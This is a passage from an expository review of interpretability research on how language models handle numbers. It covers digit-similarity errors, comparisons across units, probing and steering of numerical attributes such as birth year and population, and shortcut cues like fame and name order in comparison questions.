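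Marjieh and colleagues built thousands of such problems. For each target, they made the wrong option by lowering the first digit by one, and the right option by keeping the first digit and changing the others. With three digits, the wrong option is always 100 away from the target and the right one is always closer. They also made five-digit problems, such as a target of 25,337 with the options 15,337 and 26,886. The error rates below are averaged over both orders of the options.

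| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In this scenario, the ambiguity of "similar" can't explain the Llama models' errors.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the objection was largely right. Its ratings depended on shared digits far more than those of Llama 3.1 70B, yet it almost never chose the wrong tube, while the Llama model did in about one problem in nine. GPT-4o can evidently ignore the digits when the task calls for a magnitude, and its ratings may mostly reflect a different reading of a vague question. Similarity ratings are therefore a poor guide to which models will make mistakes. They are good at revealing which properties a model associates with numbers, but a second test is needed to establish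 whether those properties distort its answers.

Shared digits may not have caused all of the Llama models' errors. A model choosing at random would be wrong half the time, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to that on five-digit problems, so its errors there could come from confusion about long numbers as well as from a preference for matching strings. The wrong option is also always the smaller number, because its first digit is one lower. A tendency to choose the lower concentration would therefore look like a string bias, and a tendency to choose the higher one would hide a real one.

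A control could separate these explanations. When the target is 331 and the options are 357 and 231, the control would replace 231 with 228. The wrong option would still be smaller than the target and about 100 away from it, but would share none of its digits. If the model made just as many errors, shared digits could not be the cause.

### Comparing quantities with units

Numerals can also mislead when the units differ. For example, 110 is much larger than 1.2, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied such comparisons in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They used metric and imperial units of length, mixtures of the two systems, and metric units of mass, with numerals from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

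The right answer depends on what they call the quantity margin, the difference between the logarithms of the two quantities. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with base-10 logarithms and lengths in metres, it is

[log 110 − log 1.2] + [log 0.01 − log 1] ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first bracket compares the numerals and favours 110 cm. The second compares the units and favours 1.2 m. The sum is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is longer. If a model gave the numerals slightly too much weight, it would wrongly choose 110 cm.

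All the models were accurate when one quantity was much larger than the other, and accuracy fell sharply as the margin approached zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than comparisons within one system. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly splits them into groups of three, but both showed the same pattern, so it probably doesn't depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens.

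The drop in accuracy alone does not show that numerals distort the answer, because a model that converted both quantities correctly but imprecisely would also do worse on close comparisons. GPT-4.1 shows a similar pattern when it compares ordinary numbers with numbers in scientific notation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that it got 94 percent of these comparisons right and erred most often when the numbers were close.

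To find out what the errors depend on, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one option over the other and tried to predict this preference from different kinds of information. The table gives the explained variance for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller one.

| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
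|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities, converted to the same unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numerals and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When a close comparison involves two different metric units, the larger unit always comes with the smaller numeral. Knowing which numeral and which unit are larger therefore does not reveal which quantity is larger. If this information still predicts the model's preference, the model must consistently favor the same cue. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model mostly combines two rough cues, the larger numeral and the larger unit, instead of converting the quantities exactly.

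However, the gap between 0.763 and 0.022 exaggerates how much better the cues predict answers than the quantity margin does. Some comparisons use the same unit twice, so the larger numeral is the right answer and the cues would predict even the answers of a model that made no mistakes. The quantity margin is also at a disadvantage because a model that converted perfectly and answered confidently would switch abruptly from one option to the other as the margin crossed zero, and a straight line fits such a jump badly. Separate figures for pairs with different units would give a fairer comparison.

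Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states using distributed alignment search, which looks for one subspace that carries the difference between the numerals and another that carries the difference between the units. They then took a prompt, replaced the contents of its numeral subspace with those from a second prompt and the contents of its unit subspace with those from a third, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the new combination. Random answers would match half the time.

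The replacement worked best at the end of the second quantity, where the model has read both numerals and both units. At every reported layer, it worked better than replacing subspaces for the two converted quantities, or for the four numerals and units separately. These alternatives also beat chance, so the model seems to represent the converted quantities to some extent. The ranking held for most layers in the other models tested, and for Qwen3-4B-Base in every unit system.

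This is good evidence that the models compare numerals with numerals and units with units, and that both comparisons affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models do this crudely. Sasaki and colleagues calculated the expected answer after each replacement by adding the exact differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that added them precisely would also pass the test. The case for rough cues therefore rests mainly on the predictions in the table, and Sasaki and colleagues note that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

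This counts as concept entanglement only if the numeral influences the answer more than its unit justifies. Some influence is legitimate because the numeral is needed for the answer, unlike the area in a question about population. A direct test would ask the model which is longer, 1.2 m or a shorter length written as 1.1 m, 110 cm or 1,100 mm. The correct answer is always 1.2 m, so if the model chose the shorter length more often as its numeral grew, the numeral would be distorting the comparison.

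A model can also represent the sizes of quantities and still fail to compare them correctly. Cacioli found that the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B arranged durations from a second to a year, and distances from a metre to 1,000 km, on a roughly logarithmic scale. Yet both models performed at chance when asked to compare durations or distances.

Shared characters also matter in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of these models, including recent ones built on language models. Two widely used models treated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. When judging which of two measurements was closer to a third, the 24 models were right 68 percent of the time on average, and the best was right 75 percent of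 the time, where chance is 50 percent. Larger models were not clearly better. Giving more weight to the most informative parts of the embeddings helped only slightly, so the way software calculates similarity from them is not the only problem.

Less is known about newer chat models. Marjieh and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering, and Sasaki and colleagues tested no closed models. They did examine some written reasoning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which often converted the units explicitly and sometimes checked the conversion in both directions. When one quantity was far larger, the model sometimes wrote only that and skipped the exact comparison, which is harmless in easy cases. Sasaki and colleagues did not report the model's accuracy, so it is unknown how many errors on close comparisons such reasoning removes.

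## Correlated facts about one entity

A model asked for the area of Sapporo may also have learned the city's population, elevation and latitude, and it has to pick out the right number. Some of these quantities are correlated across cities. If the model represents area and population in overlapping ways, the population could influence the area it states. Researchers have found such overlap in open models released in 2023 and 2024, but it is much less certain whether the overlap leads to wrong answers.

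### Finding a direction for birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied how models represent numerical attributes of people and places. They chose 1,000 well-known entities for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They asked Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" For each question, they saved the number the model gave and the hidden state at the end of the name, about a third of the way through the layers.

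A hidden state in Llama 2 13B consists of 5,120 numbers. An ordinary regression with 5,120 inputs and only 1,000 people can fit the data perfectly by chance, so Heinzerling and Inui first reduced the hidden state to a few directions. They used partial least squares (PLS), which picks directions that vary together with birth year. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and these may have nothing to do with birth year.

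The difference is easy to see in an invented case with four people and hidden states of only two numbers.

| Person | Birth year | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1850 | 10 | −3 |
| B | 1900 | −10 | −1 |
| C | 1950 | −10 | 1 |
| D | 2000 | 10 | 3 |

PCA would select the first number because it varies most, even though that number is 10 for both the earliest and the latest person and has zero covariance with birth year. PLS weights each number in proportion to its covariance with the property, so here it puts all the weight on the second number, where one unit corresponds to 25 years. In a real model, thousands of numbers get some weight, and their weighted sum is the first PLS component. To find the next component, PLS subtracts what the first one explains and repeats the procedure on the remainder.

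For Llama 2 13B, seven components explained 91 percent of the variation in the birth years the model stated. The figure was at least 79 percent for every other property except elevation, where it was 43 percent. In all four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95 percent of the best score. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the hidden states with random ones, PLS found no predictive subspace, so the result doesn't just come from fitting many numbers to few examples.

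### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

A direction may predict the year the model states without influencing it. To test for influence, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of each direction to the hidden states around the name and asked the question again. An edit strength of 1 or −1 corresponds to the extremes they had seen in the training data. Llama 2 13B correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902 without any edit.

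| Edit strength | Stated birth year, component 1 | Stated birth year, component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Component 1 was the best predictor of birth year, but editing component 5 gave better control over the answer. The rank correlation between edit strength and stated year was 0.98 for component 5 and 0.91 for component 1. One edit to component 1 changed Popper's stated birth year to 1619.

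Edits to population had cruder effects. Before editing, Llama 2 13B gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. The smallest upward edit raised this to 10 million, and stronger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two are familiar figures for the populations of China and the Earth, and probably common in training text. Editing along this direction seems to increase the number without keeping it plausible for a town.

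Across 100 entities not used to find the directions, the average rank correlation between edit strength and stated value was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from the hidden states but one of the easiest to edit. Tiwari and colleagues, studying truth and falsehood, found a similar mismatch between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer.

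### Side effects on other attributes

Heinzerling and Inui then made the same edits while asking about other properties. Edits along the birth-year direction also changed the death years that Llama 2 13B gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Across all combinations of properties, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the property they meant to edit and 0.58 for the others. The averages were closer in Llama 2 7B, at 0.65 and 0.53.

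They suggest that the smaller model mostly uses a shared subspace running from small to large, which it converts into years or people depending on the question. They suggest the larger model combines such a subspace with more specific ones. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

Some side effects are reasonable. Popper died in 1994, so if he had been born in 1968 he would have died at 26, and a model that moves both dates may be keeping them consistent. Heinzerling and Inui raise this objection themselves. However, it can't explain most of the average, which includes pairs like birth year and population that no single entity has. Many of the geographical properties are also nearly unrelated. In Wikidata, Takagi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05 between latitude and longitude, and 0.01 between elevation and longitude.

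A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a side effect. The correlation would be 1 whether an edit moved the death year by one year at each step or by fifty. So the figures show that other answers shifted fairly consistently, but not how far.

The comparison between the two Llama models also doesn't control for the relative strength of the edits. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the same steering strength can be a quite different fraction of the hidden state's size in different models. In the Qwen3 family, this fraction rose and fell irregularly with model size. Heinzerling and Inui scaled their edits to the range of values in the training data, not to the size of the hidden state, so the edits may have been relatively stronger or weaker in the 7B model than in the 13B model.

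The side effects may also come partly from PLS itself. PLS selects directions only for how well they predict the property, so it doesn't exclude directions that also influence other properties. The benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) sets the harder task of finding a feature that controls one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of *RAVEL*, reports that methods can generally separate a city's country, continent and language. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how to train a subspace for this separation in Llama 3.1 8B. The training rewards the subspace for changing the model's answer about a city's language and penalises it for changing answers about the city's continent, country, latitude, longitude or time zone.

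In both cases the attributes the researchers set out to control were words, so these results don't show that area and population can be separated. But they make it likely that a method designed to avoid side effects would produce fewer than PLS did. Heinzerling and Inui suggest adding a similar constraint to their method.

They also left open whether models use these directions to compare entities. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this with questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They kept only people and places whose birth year, death year or latitude Llama 3 8B could state correctly, then edited the hidden state for the second name along the first PLS component. This changed answers about birth and death years considerably more often than adding a random direction did. The difference was smaller for latitude, but the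 model got only about 56 percent of latitude comparisons right before any edits. Edits for birth year also changed answers in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the way the edit should have caused. Their result is good evidence that the birth-year direction affects comparisons, but it doesn't show how precise that effect is. They did not test whether the edits also changed answers about other attributes.

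### Fidelity and contamination

Takagi and colleagues measured the overlap without editing anything. They collected data on 402 people whose birth year, death year and start of career are in Wikidata, and on 777 places with a known area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 3B and 32B. For each attribute, they trained a PLS probe on 1,000 entities, then checked how accurately it predicted both that attribute and the others.

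An area probe will predict population to some extent even if it reads nothing but area, because large places tend to have more people. Takagi and colleagues corrected for this with partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things are related once the influence of a third is removed. If Ŷ is the probe's prediction, Y the attribute of interest and Z the attribute to control for, the partial correlation is

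r(Ŷ, Y | Z) = [r(Ŷ, Y) − r(Ŷ, Z) × r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(Ŷ, Z)²) × (1 − r(Y, Z)²)]

They used it to define two quantities. Fidelity is the correlation between a probe's predictions and its own attribute, controlling for the other attribute. Contamination is the correlation between the probe's predictions and the other attribute, controlling for its own attribute.

Suppose the predictions of an area probe have a correlation of 0.60 with area and 0.70 with population. These two figures are invented, but the correlation of 0.574 between area and population is the real one from Wikidata. If the predictions depended only on population, they would still have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.574 ≈ 0.40 with area. The formula subtracts this part and rescales the rest:

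fidelity = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.51 × 0.67) ≈ 0.34

Exchanging area and population in the formula gives the contamination:

contamination = (0.70 − 0.60 × 0.574) / √(0.64 × 0.67) ≈ 0.54

So a probe that seemed to predict area fairly well turns out to be mainly a population probe.

This example uses the same predictions to calculate fidelity and contamination, while Takagi and colleagues used different predictions for each. For the area probe, they calculated fidelity from hidden states for questions about area, and contamination from hidden states for questions about population. This makes contamination harder to interpret. A model might have a single direction that represents whichever quantity the question is about, area in one case and population in the other. The area probe would then look contaminated even if the model never used one quantity in place of the other.

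They also ran the probes on prompts that contained only a name, such as "Texas", where this can't happen because there is no question. The average correlation strength between a probe's predictions and the other attributes fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.29 to 0.20 in the 70B model. Most of the overlap was therefore present without any question. But these averages do not control for real correlations, so they include some overlap that an accurate probe would also show.

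### Which attributes dominate

The overlap was not symmetrical. Takagi and colleagues examined two pairs of attributes most closely and give these approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Career start | above 0.3 at its peak | below 0.2 |
| Career start | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
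| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The birth-year probe mostly captured birth year, but the career-start probe captured more information about birth year than about career start. It also predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, but its probes mixed the two attributes less.

Takagi and colleagues also describe population as dominating area. The area probe was clearly more contaminated than the population probe, but the approximate values don't show that it tracked population more closely than area.

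They suggest that models learn common facts more firmly, and that rarer facts get mixed up with related ones. This is plausible, since texts probably mention a person's birth year more often than the year their career began. But they didn't measure how often each fact appears in the training data. Fame may also influence answers more directly, as a cue in comparison questions.

Sensible guessing could produce the same pattern. A model that never learned when a violinist started performing can add about twenty years to her birth year and will usually be close. Because Takagi and colleagues compared the probes' predictions with the true values, a fact the model doesn't know lowers fidelity, as does a fact it confuses with another. El-Shangiti and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out entities the model didn't know.

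The result for careers is also fragile for a statistical reason. In the larger Wikidata sample, birth year and career start have a correlation of 0.98, so controlling for one leaves only about 4 percent of the variation in the other. Tiny differences in a probe's correlations with the two dates therefore have large effects on the partial correlations. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with birth year and 0.90 with career start, the partial correlations would be 0.32 and 0.10. A slight inconsistency in how Wikidata records the start of a career could produce such a gap, even if the model represented the two dates separately.

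Area and population are better evidence because their correlation is much lower. With 777 places, the standard error of each partial correlation is less than 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences in the table.

But the formula controls for only one attribute at a time, and places differ in many ways. Countries tend to have larger areas and populations than towns, so a probe that partly detected whether a place was a country or a town would predict both. Controlling for area would not fully remove this effect. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and recommend methods that can handle several confounders at once.

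### Whether models exaggerate real correlations

Takagi and colleagues conclude that models "tend to systematically amplify" the correlations between attributes, because probes for one attribute predicted another better than the real relationship between the two should allow. For example, the real correlation between area and population is 0.574. If an area probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with area and contained no other information about population, their correlation with population should be 0.80 × 0.574 ≈ 0.46. In some cases, a probe's predictions correlated with the other attribute at least as strongly as the two attributes correlate in reality.

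A high value of this kind shows that the probe picks up information about the other attribute, but not that the model overestimates the population of large places. An area probe could have a correlation of 0.90 with population just because it reads a direction that the model also uses for population. The probe's accuracy on population and the real correlation between area and population are different quantities, so the first being larger than the second is weak evidence of exaggeration.

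Researchers could test this better by asking the model for the area and population of several thousand places and calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation well above the real one for the same places would mean the model exaggerates the relationship. The correlation would also be too high if the model used population to estimate areas it hadn't learned, so researchers would need to repeat the analysis on places it has learned a lot about.

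The effect of model size on this overlap is also unclear. In an additional analysis, Takagi and colleagues picked the probe settings that gave the strongest correlations for each pair of attributes. With these settings, the larger Llama model had more overlap than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model had less. The analysis covered only two sizes from each family, all from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

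They also did not find a single subspace that represents the size of everything. In some cases, mostly in the Llama models, probes for facts about people partly predicted facts about places, which suggests some sharing across unrelated properties. The amount of sharing varied between models.

Results on plain numbers are similarly mixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* examined 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, including newer Qwen3 models. Every model had neurons that responded strongly to the size of numbers. Some neurons' activity rose or fell steadily as the number grew, while others responded most to a particular size. A linear probe can easily use the steady neurons, but a neuron that peaks in the middle gives the same value for a small number and a large one. PLS may therefore miss part of how a model represents quantities.

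AlQuabeh and colleagues found another limitation of PLS, which did not show the closer spacing of large numbers that appeared in their PCA results. They suggest that earlier studies may have overlooked this spacing partly because a logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a narrow range. Takagi and colleagues used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so uneven spacing is less of a problem for their comparisons.

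### From overlap to wrong answers

A probe's accuracy also depends on the text it is tested on. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a probe for the size of numbers in Mistral-7B explained more than 99.8 percent of the variation when the prompts had a fixed, artificial format, but 51 percent when the numbers came from scientific papers. Takagi and colleagues asked about each attribute with a single question template, so their fidelity and contamination values may not hold for the varied ways users ask about places and people.

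Nobody seems to have shown that models with more contaminated attributes state more wrong values. Takagi and colleagues did not compare contamination with the areas or birth years the models gave. Their separate experiment analysing answers concerned irrelevant numbers in the prompt. El-Shangiti and colleagues write that they did not analyse the models' mistakes in depth. Heinzerling and Inui changed answers, but only by shifting hidden states along a chosen direction, often much further than an ordinary question might shift them.

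Researchers could test for this by applying the partial correlation formula to a model's answers instead of to probe predictions. They would ask the model for the areas of many places and calculate the correlation between stated area and population, controlling for true area. A positive result would mean that, among places of equal size, the model tends to give larger areas for those with more people. This could be reasonable guesswork when the model doesn't know the area. The clearest cases of distortion would be places whose area the model reliably gets right with one wording of the question but overstates or understates, in line with population, with another.

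This test would also work on closed models and on models that reason before answering. Finding the cause would require an intervention like the one Cho and colleagues used for ratings. They ablated the direction for morality, which raised the correlation between models' economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. For places, the equivalent would be to ablate the population subspace and check whether the models state areas more accurately.

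If area and population share directions, removing the population directions will also remove some of what the model knows about area, so its answers about area could get worse even if population had been distorting them. Researchers would first need to find a population subspace they can remove while leaving correct answers about area intact. *RAVEL* tests for this kind of separation.

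## Fame, word association and order in comparison questions

A model's answer about the length of a river can also depend on how famous the river is. Fame often correlates with size, so a model may learn to use it as a shortcut instead of relying on the relevant knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fame had a small effect on the models' choices, and association with words like "longest" had a slightly smaller one. The order of the two names in the question had the largest effect, although order is not a concept people associate with size.

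### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

The questions covered ten attributes, including the length of rivers, the population of cities, the capacity of stadiums, the atomic number of elements and the hotness of peppers. For most attributes, Lehmann's team took about 1,000 of the most popular examples in Wikidata. They paired each example with two others picked at random, one from the half with lower values and one from the half with higher values, so that the pairs included both close and easy comparisons. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger of the two and three for the smaller, and each wording was used with the names in both orders.

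When they asked for the numbers separately, they used three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. This gave them three figures for each model:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct choices that are right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of pairs that the model's own numbers put in the right order.
- Internal consistency is the share of direct choices that agree with the order of the model's own numbers.

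Numerical accuracy was consistently higher than pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, from barely above chance in the smallest models, but numerical accuracy did not always rise. Numerical estimates from Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B put the pairs in the correct order more often than those from some much larger models, but the two smaller models were less accurate when choosing directly. Better knowledge alone therefore does not explain the larger models' higher pairwise accuracy.

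Two details of the method probably widen the gap between numbers and choices. When an answer contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the true value. It did this because models sometimes mention a year or give several units, but it gave the numbers an advantage that the choices did not have. For cities, the number prompts asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts asked only which city had the larger population, so a model could rank two cities differently without contradicting itself. Neither detail seems likely to explain a gap across ten attributes.

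### The three cues

Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity with QRank, which ranks Wikidata entities by page views. The popularity cue favours the entity with more views.

Word association was harder to measure. They wanted to know whether a name tends to occur with words for high values, such as "longest", or with words for low values, such as "shortest". As a stand-in for counting, they used ConceptNet Numberbatch, a published set of word embeddings in which words with similar uses lie close together. For each attribute, they averaged the embeddings of five words for high values (v⁺) and of five words for low values (v⁻). They then scored each entity by the cosine similarity between its own embedding e and the difference between the averages:

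score = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

The cue favours the entity with the higher score, and it is often wrong. For example, it favours the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres high) over the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 metres).

The third cue is the position of the names in the prompt. A tendency to pick the first name could affect any choice between two options, whether or not it involved size. Errors from this cue are position effects, so only popularity and word association can provide evidence of concept entanglement.

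### Separating fame from height

Mount Everest is both famous and high, so a model that relies on fame can pick it as the higher mountain without using its height. People also often call it the tallest, so word association favours the same answer. Most pairs are less clear-cut, but these cues still often match the correct answer. The more popular country has the larger population in 68 percent of the pairs, and the more popular stadium has the larger capacity in 65 percent. But the more popular chemical element has the higher atomic number in only 24 percent of pairs, because light elements like hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the familiar ones.

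The cues also overlap with each other, so one can get the blame for another's effect. Lehmann and colleagues measured each effect with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (accuracy when the cue favours the right answer) / (accuracy when the cue favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Suppose a model ignores fame but is influenced by word association, so that it gets 70 percent of comparisons right when word association favours the higher mountain and 50 percent when it favours the lower one. Suppose also that fame and word association favour the same mountain in 80 percent of pairs.

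| Pairs used (invented figures) | Accuracy when the higher mountain is more famous | Accuracy when it is less famous | Risk ratio for fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% | 1.22 |
| Pairs in which the two cues are independent | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% | 1.00 |

Fame seems to have a clear effect when all the pairs are analyzed together, although the model never used it. The effect disappears when fame and word association vary independently.

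Lehmann's team therefore built what they call a balanced, orthogonal subset. They labelled every comparison with four yes-or-no features: whether popularity favoured the right answer, whether word association did, whether the larger entity came first, and whether the model's own numbers were in the right order. For each wording of the question, they counted the comparisons in the rarest of the 16 possible combinations and drew the same number from each of the others. "Balanced" means that each feature is present in half of the comparisons, and "orthogonal" means that the features vary independently of one another.

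This discards a lot of data. For Qwen3-32B, it left 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons and only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons. Because 90 is not divisible by 16, some of the smallest subsets can't have been exactly balanced across the sixteen groups. Most of the large subsets do divide evenly, and they supply nearly all of the data.

### How strong each cue was

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
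| Order of the names | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest cue in every model |
| Model's own numbers in the right order | Around 1.5 in the largest models |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |

If a model is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 means that it is right 67 percent of the time when the larger entity is in the position the model picks more often, and 33 percent when it isn't. Models differ in which position they pick more often, so Lehmann and colleagues inverted any order ratio below 1. In most small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right.

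Popularity had a much smaller effect. With a ratio of 1.2, a model that is right 60 percent of the time overall would be right 65.5 percent of the time when the larger entity is the more famous one and 54.5 percent of the time when it is the less famous one.

The same gain in accuracy gives a smaller ratio in a more accurate model. An increase from 50 to 60 percent gives a ratio of 1.2, but one from 80 to 90 percent gives only 1.125, so the researchers warn against comparing ratios between models. The warning also applies to their own observation that knowledge matters more in larger models, although other parts of the study support that observation better.

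A fame effect could come from entanglement, where the model associates fame with size, or the model might just tend to name the more familiar option, whatever the question. Questions that ask for the smaller entity help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the longer of two rivers is also the more famous. Naming the famous river gives the right answer when the question asks for the longer one and the wrong answer when it asks for the shorter one, so the effects of this habit should largely cancel out across the two kinds of question. An association between fame and length helps the model answer both kinds correctly. The popularity effect remained when the study combined both kinds, which suggests that at least some of it is a real association. Separate ratios for the two kinds of question would test this more directly.

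### Predicting the choice from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a model's choices from the cues, without knowing any facts about the entities. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes from a weighted sum:

log-odds of choosing the first name = a + b × (first is more popular) + c × (first has the stronger word association)

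The constant a captures any general preference for the first or second name. The three weights were fitted separately for each model, attribute and wording, then tested on comparisons left out of the fitting. The predictions matched 59 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's choices and 70 percent of OLMo 2 7B's, with the other models in between. For OLMo 2 7B's choices between countries, the figure was 81 percent.

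The cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. The researchers take this as evidence that shortcuts largely override knowledge in small models. For the larger models, the numbers predicted the choices only slightly better than the cues did.

However, the shortcut may mostly depend on the order of the names. A model's numbers imply the same answer in either order. If a model always picked the first name, its numbers would match exactly half of its choices, while the constant a would predict all of them. A regression with only the constant would show how much fame and word association add to the predictions.

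They then sorted every choice into one of four cases.

| Case | What the model's direct choice agrees with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its numbers, but not the cues | It used its knowledge |
| 2 | Both | Either |
| 3 | The cues, but not its numbers | It used shortcuts |
| 4 | Neither | Noise or an unknown cue |

Small models such as Llama 3.2 1B had more choices in Case 3 than in Case 1, while larger models had more in Case 1. Choices were usually right in Case 1 and usually wrong in Case 3. Case 4 was rare in most models, so the researchers conclude that knowledge and the three cues explain most choices. But a choice in Case 4 disagrees with both predictions, which is possible with two options only when the predictions agree. If the numbers and the cues agreed half of the time, even a model that chose at random would have only a quarter of its choices in Case 4. The share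 would have to be well below a quarter to be strong evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

In Case 2, numbers and cues favour the same answer, so either could explain the model's choice. To separate them, the researchers repeated these questions with the names reversed, which changes only the order cue. Small and medium-sized models often switched to the other entity, as the regression predicted. In the largest models, around 30 percent of these choices stayed the same even though the cues now favoured the other entity. In about half of the choices, the answer and both predictions stayed the same, so the cause remained unclear.

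Larger models also followed their stated numbers more when those numbers were far apart or accurate. In the 32B models, the gap between the two stated numbers was 0.79 standard deviations larger in Case 1 than in Case 3, compared with 0.04 in the 1B models. The researchers suggest that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts. A simpler explanation that would also fit is that models always compare rough internal estimates, and the numbers they state are rough too. Their choices would then contradict their stated numbers mainly when the two values were close, and some of those choices would match the cues by chance and be counted in Case 3.

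### What else could explain the fame effect

Balancing removes only the influence of features that the researchers measured. They did not balance the size of the gap between the two true values, and this gap may differ with popularity. When the more famous river is longer, the pair may be something like the Nile and a minor tributary. Pairs in which the less famous river is longer are probably closer in length on average. The first kind of pair would then be easier even for a model that ignored fame. Balancing by whether the model's own numbers were in the right order removes only some of this difference.

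Lehmann and colleagues estimated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be, using a quantity called the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio. To explain away an effect, an unmeasured factor would need to be related to both the cue and accuracy by a ratio of at least the E-value. For order in Qwen3-1.7B, the E-value is 3.28, so only a very strong factor could explain away the effect. Confounding is also less of a concern for order because every pair appeared in both orders. For popularity and word association, the E-values are only about 1.1 to 1.6, and the gap in true values could plausibly be that strong a factor. For example, a model that got 80 percent of wide comparisons right and 55 percent of close ones would have a ratio of 1.45 for accuracy.

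By the same formula, a risk ratio of 1.05 gives an E-value of 1.28, and one of 1.25 gives 1.81. The reported E-values range from about 1.1 to 1.6, so some of the effects must be weaker than the ranges in the table above suggest.

The popularity measure has the opposite problem, because it may understate the effect. Page views measure readers' interest, not how often a name appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared the two for 2,000 entities, using the complete training text of the OLMo 3 models. The rank correlation was 0.76 overall, but this is inflated because the sample contained only the rarest and most common names. Among the common names alone, it was 0.41 on average and 0.70 for places. Lehmann's team also studied well-known entities, so their measure was probably good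 for places but rougher for other things. Random measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

The word-association score is a more indirect measure, because embeddings can be similar for reasons other than words occurring together. Some of the chosen words also do not describe the attribute. The list for the number of students at a university includes "prestigious", which is closer to fame than to size, and the list for the population of countries includes "powerful". This effect is the weakest of the three, with risk ratios of only 1.05 to 1.15, and its meaning is the least clear.

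### How the shortcuts develop in training

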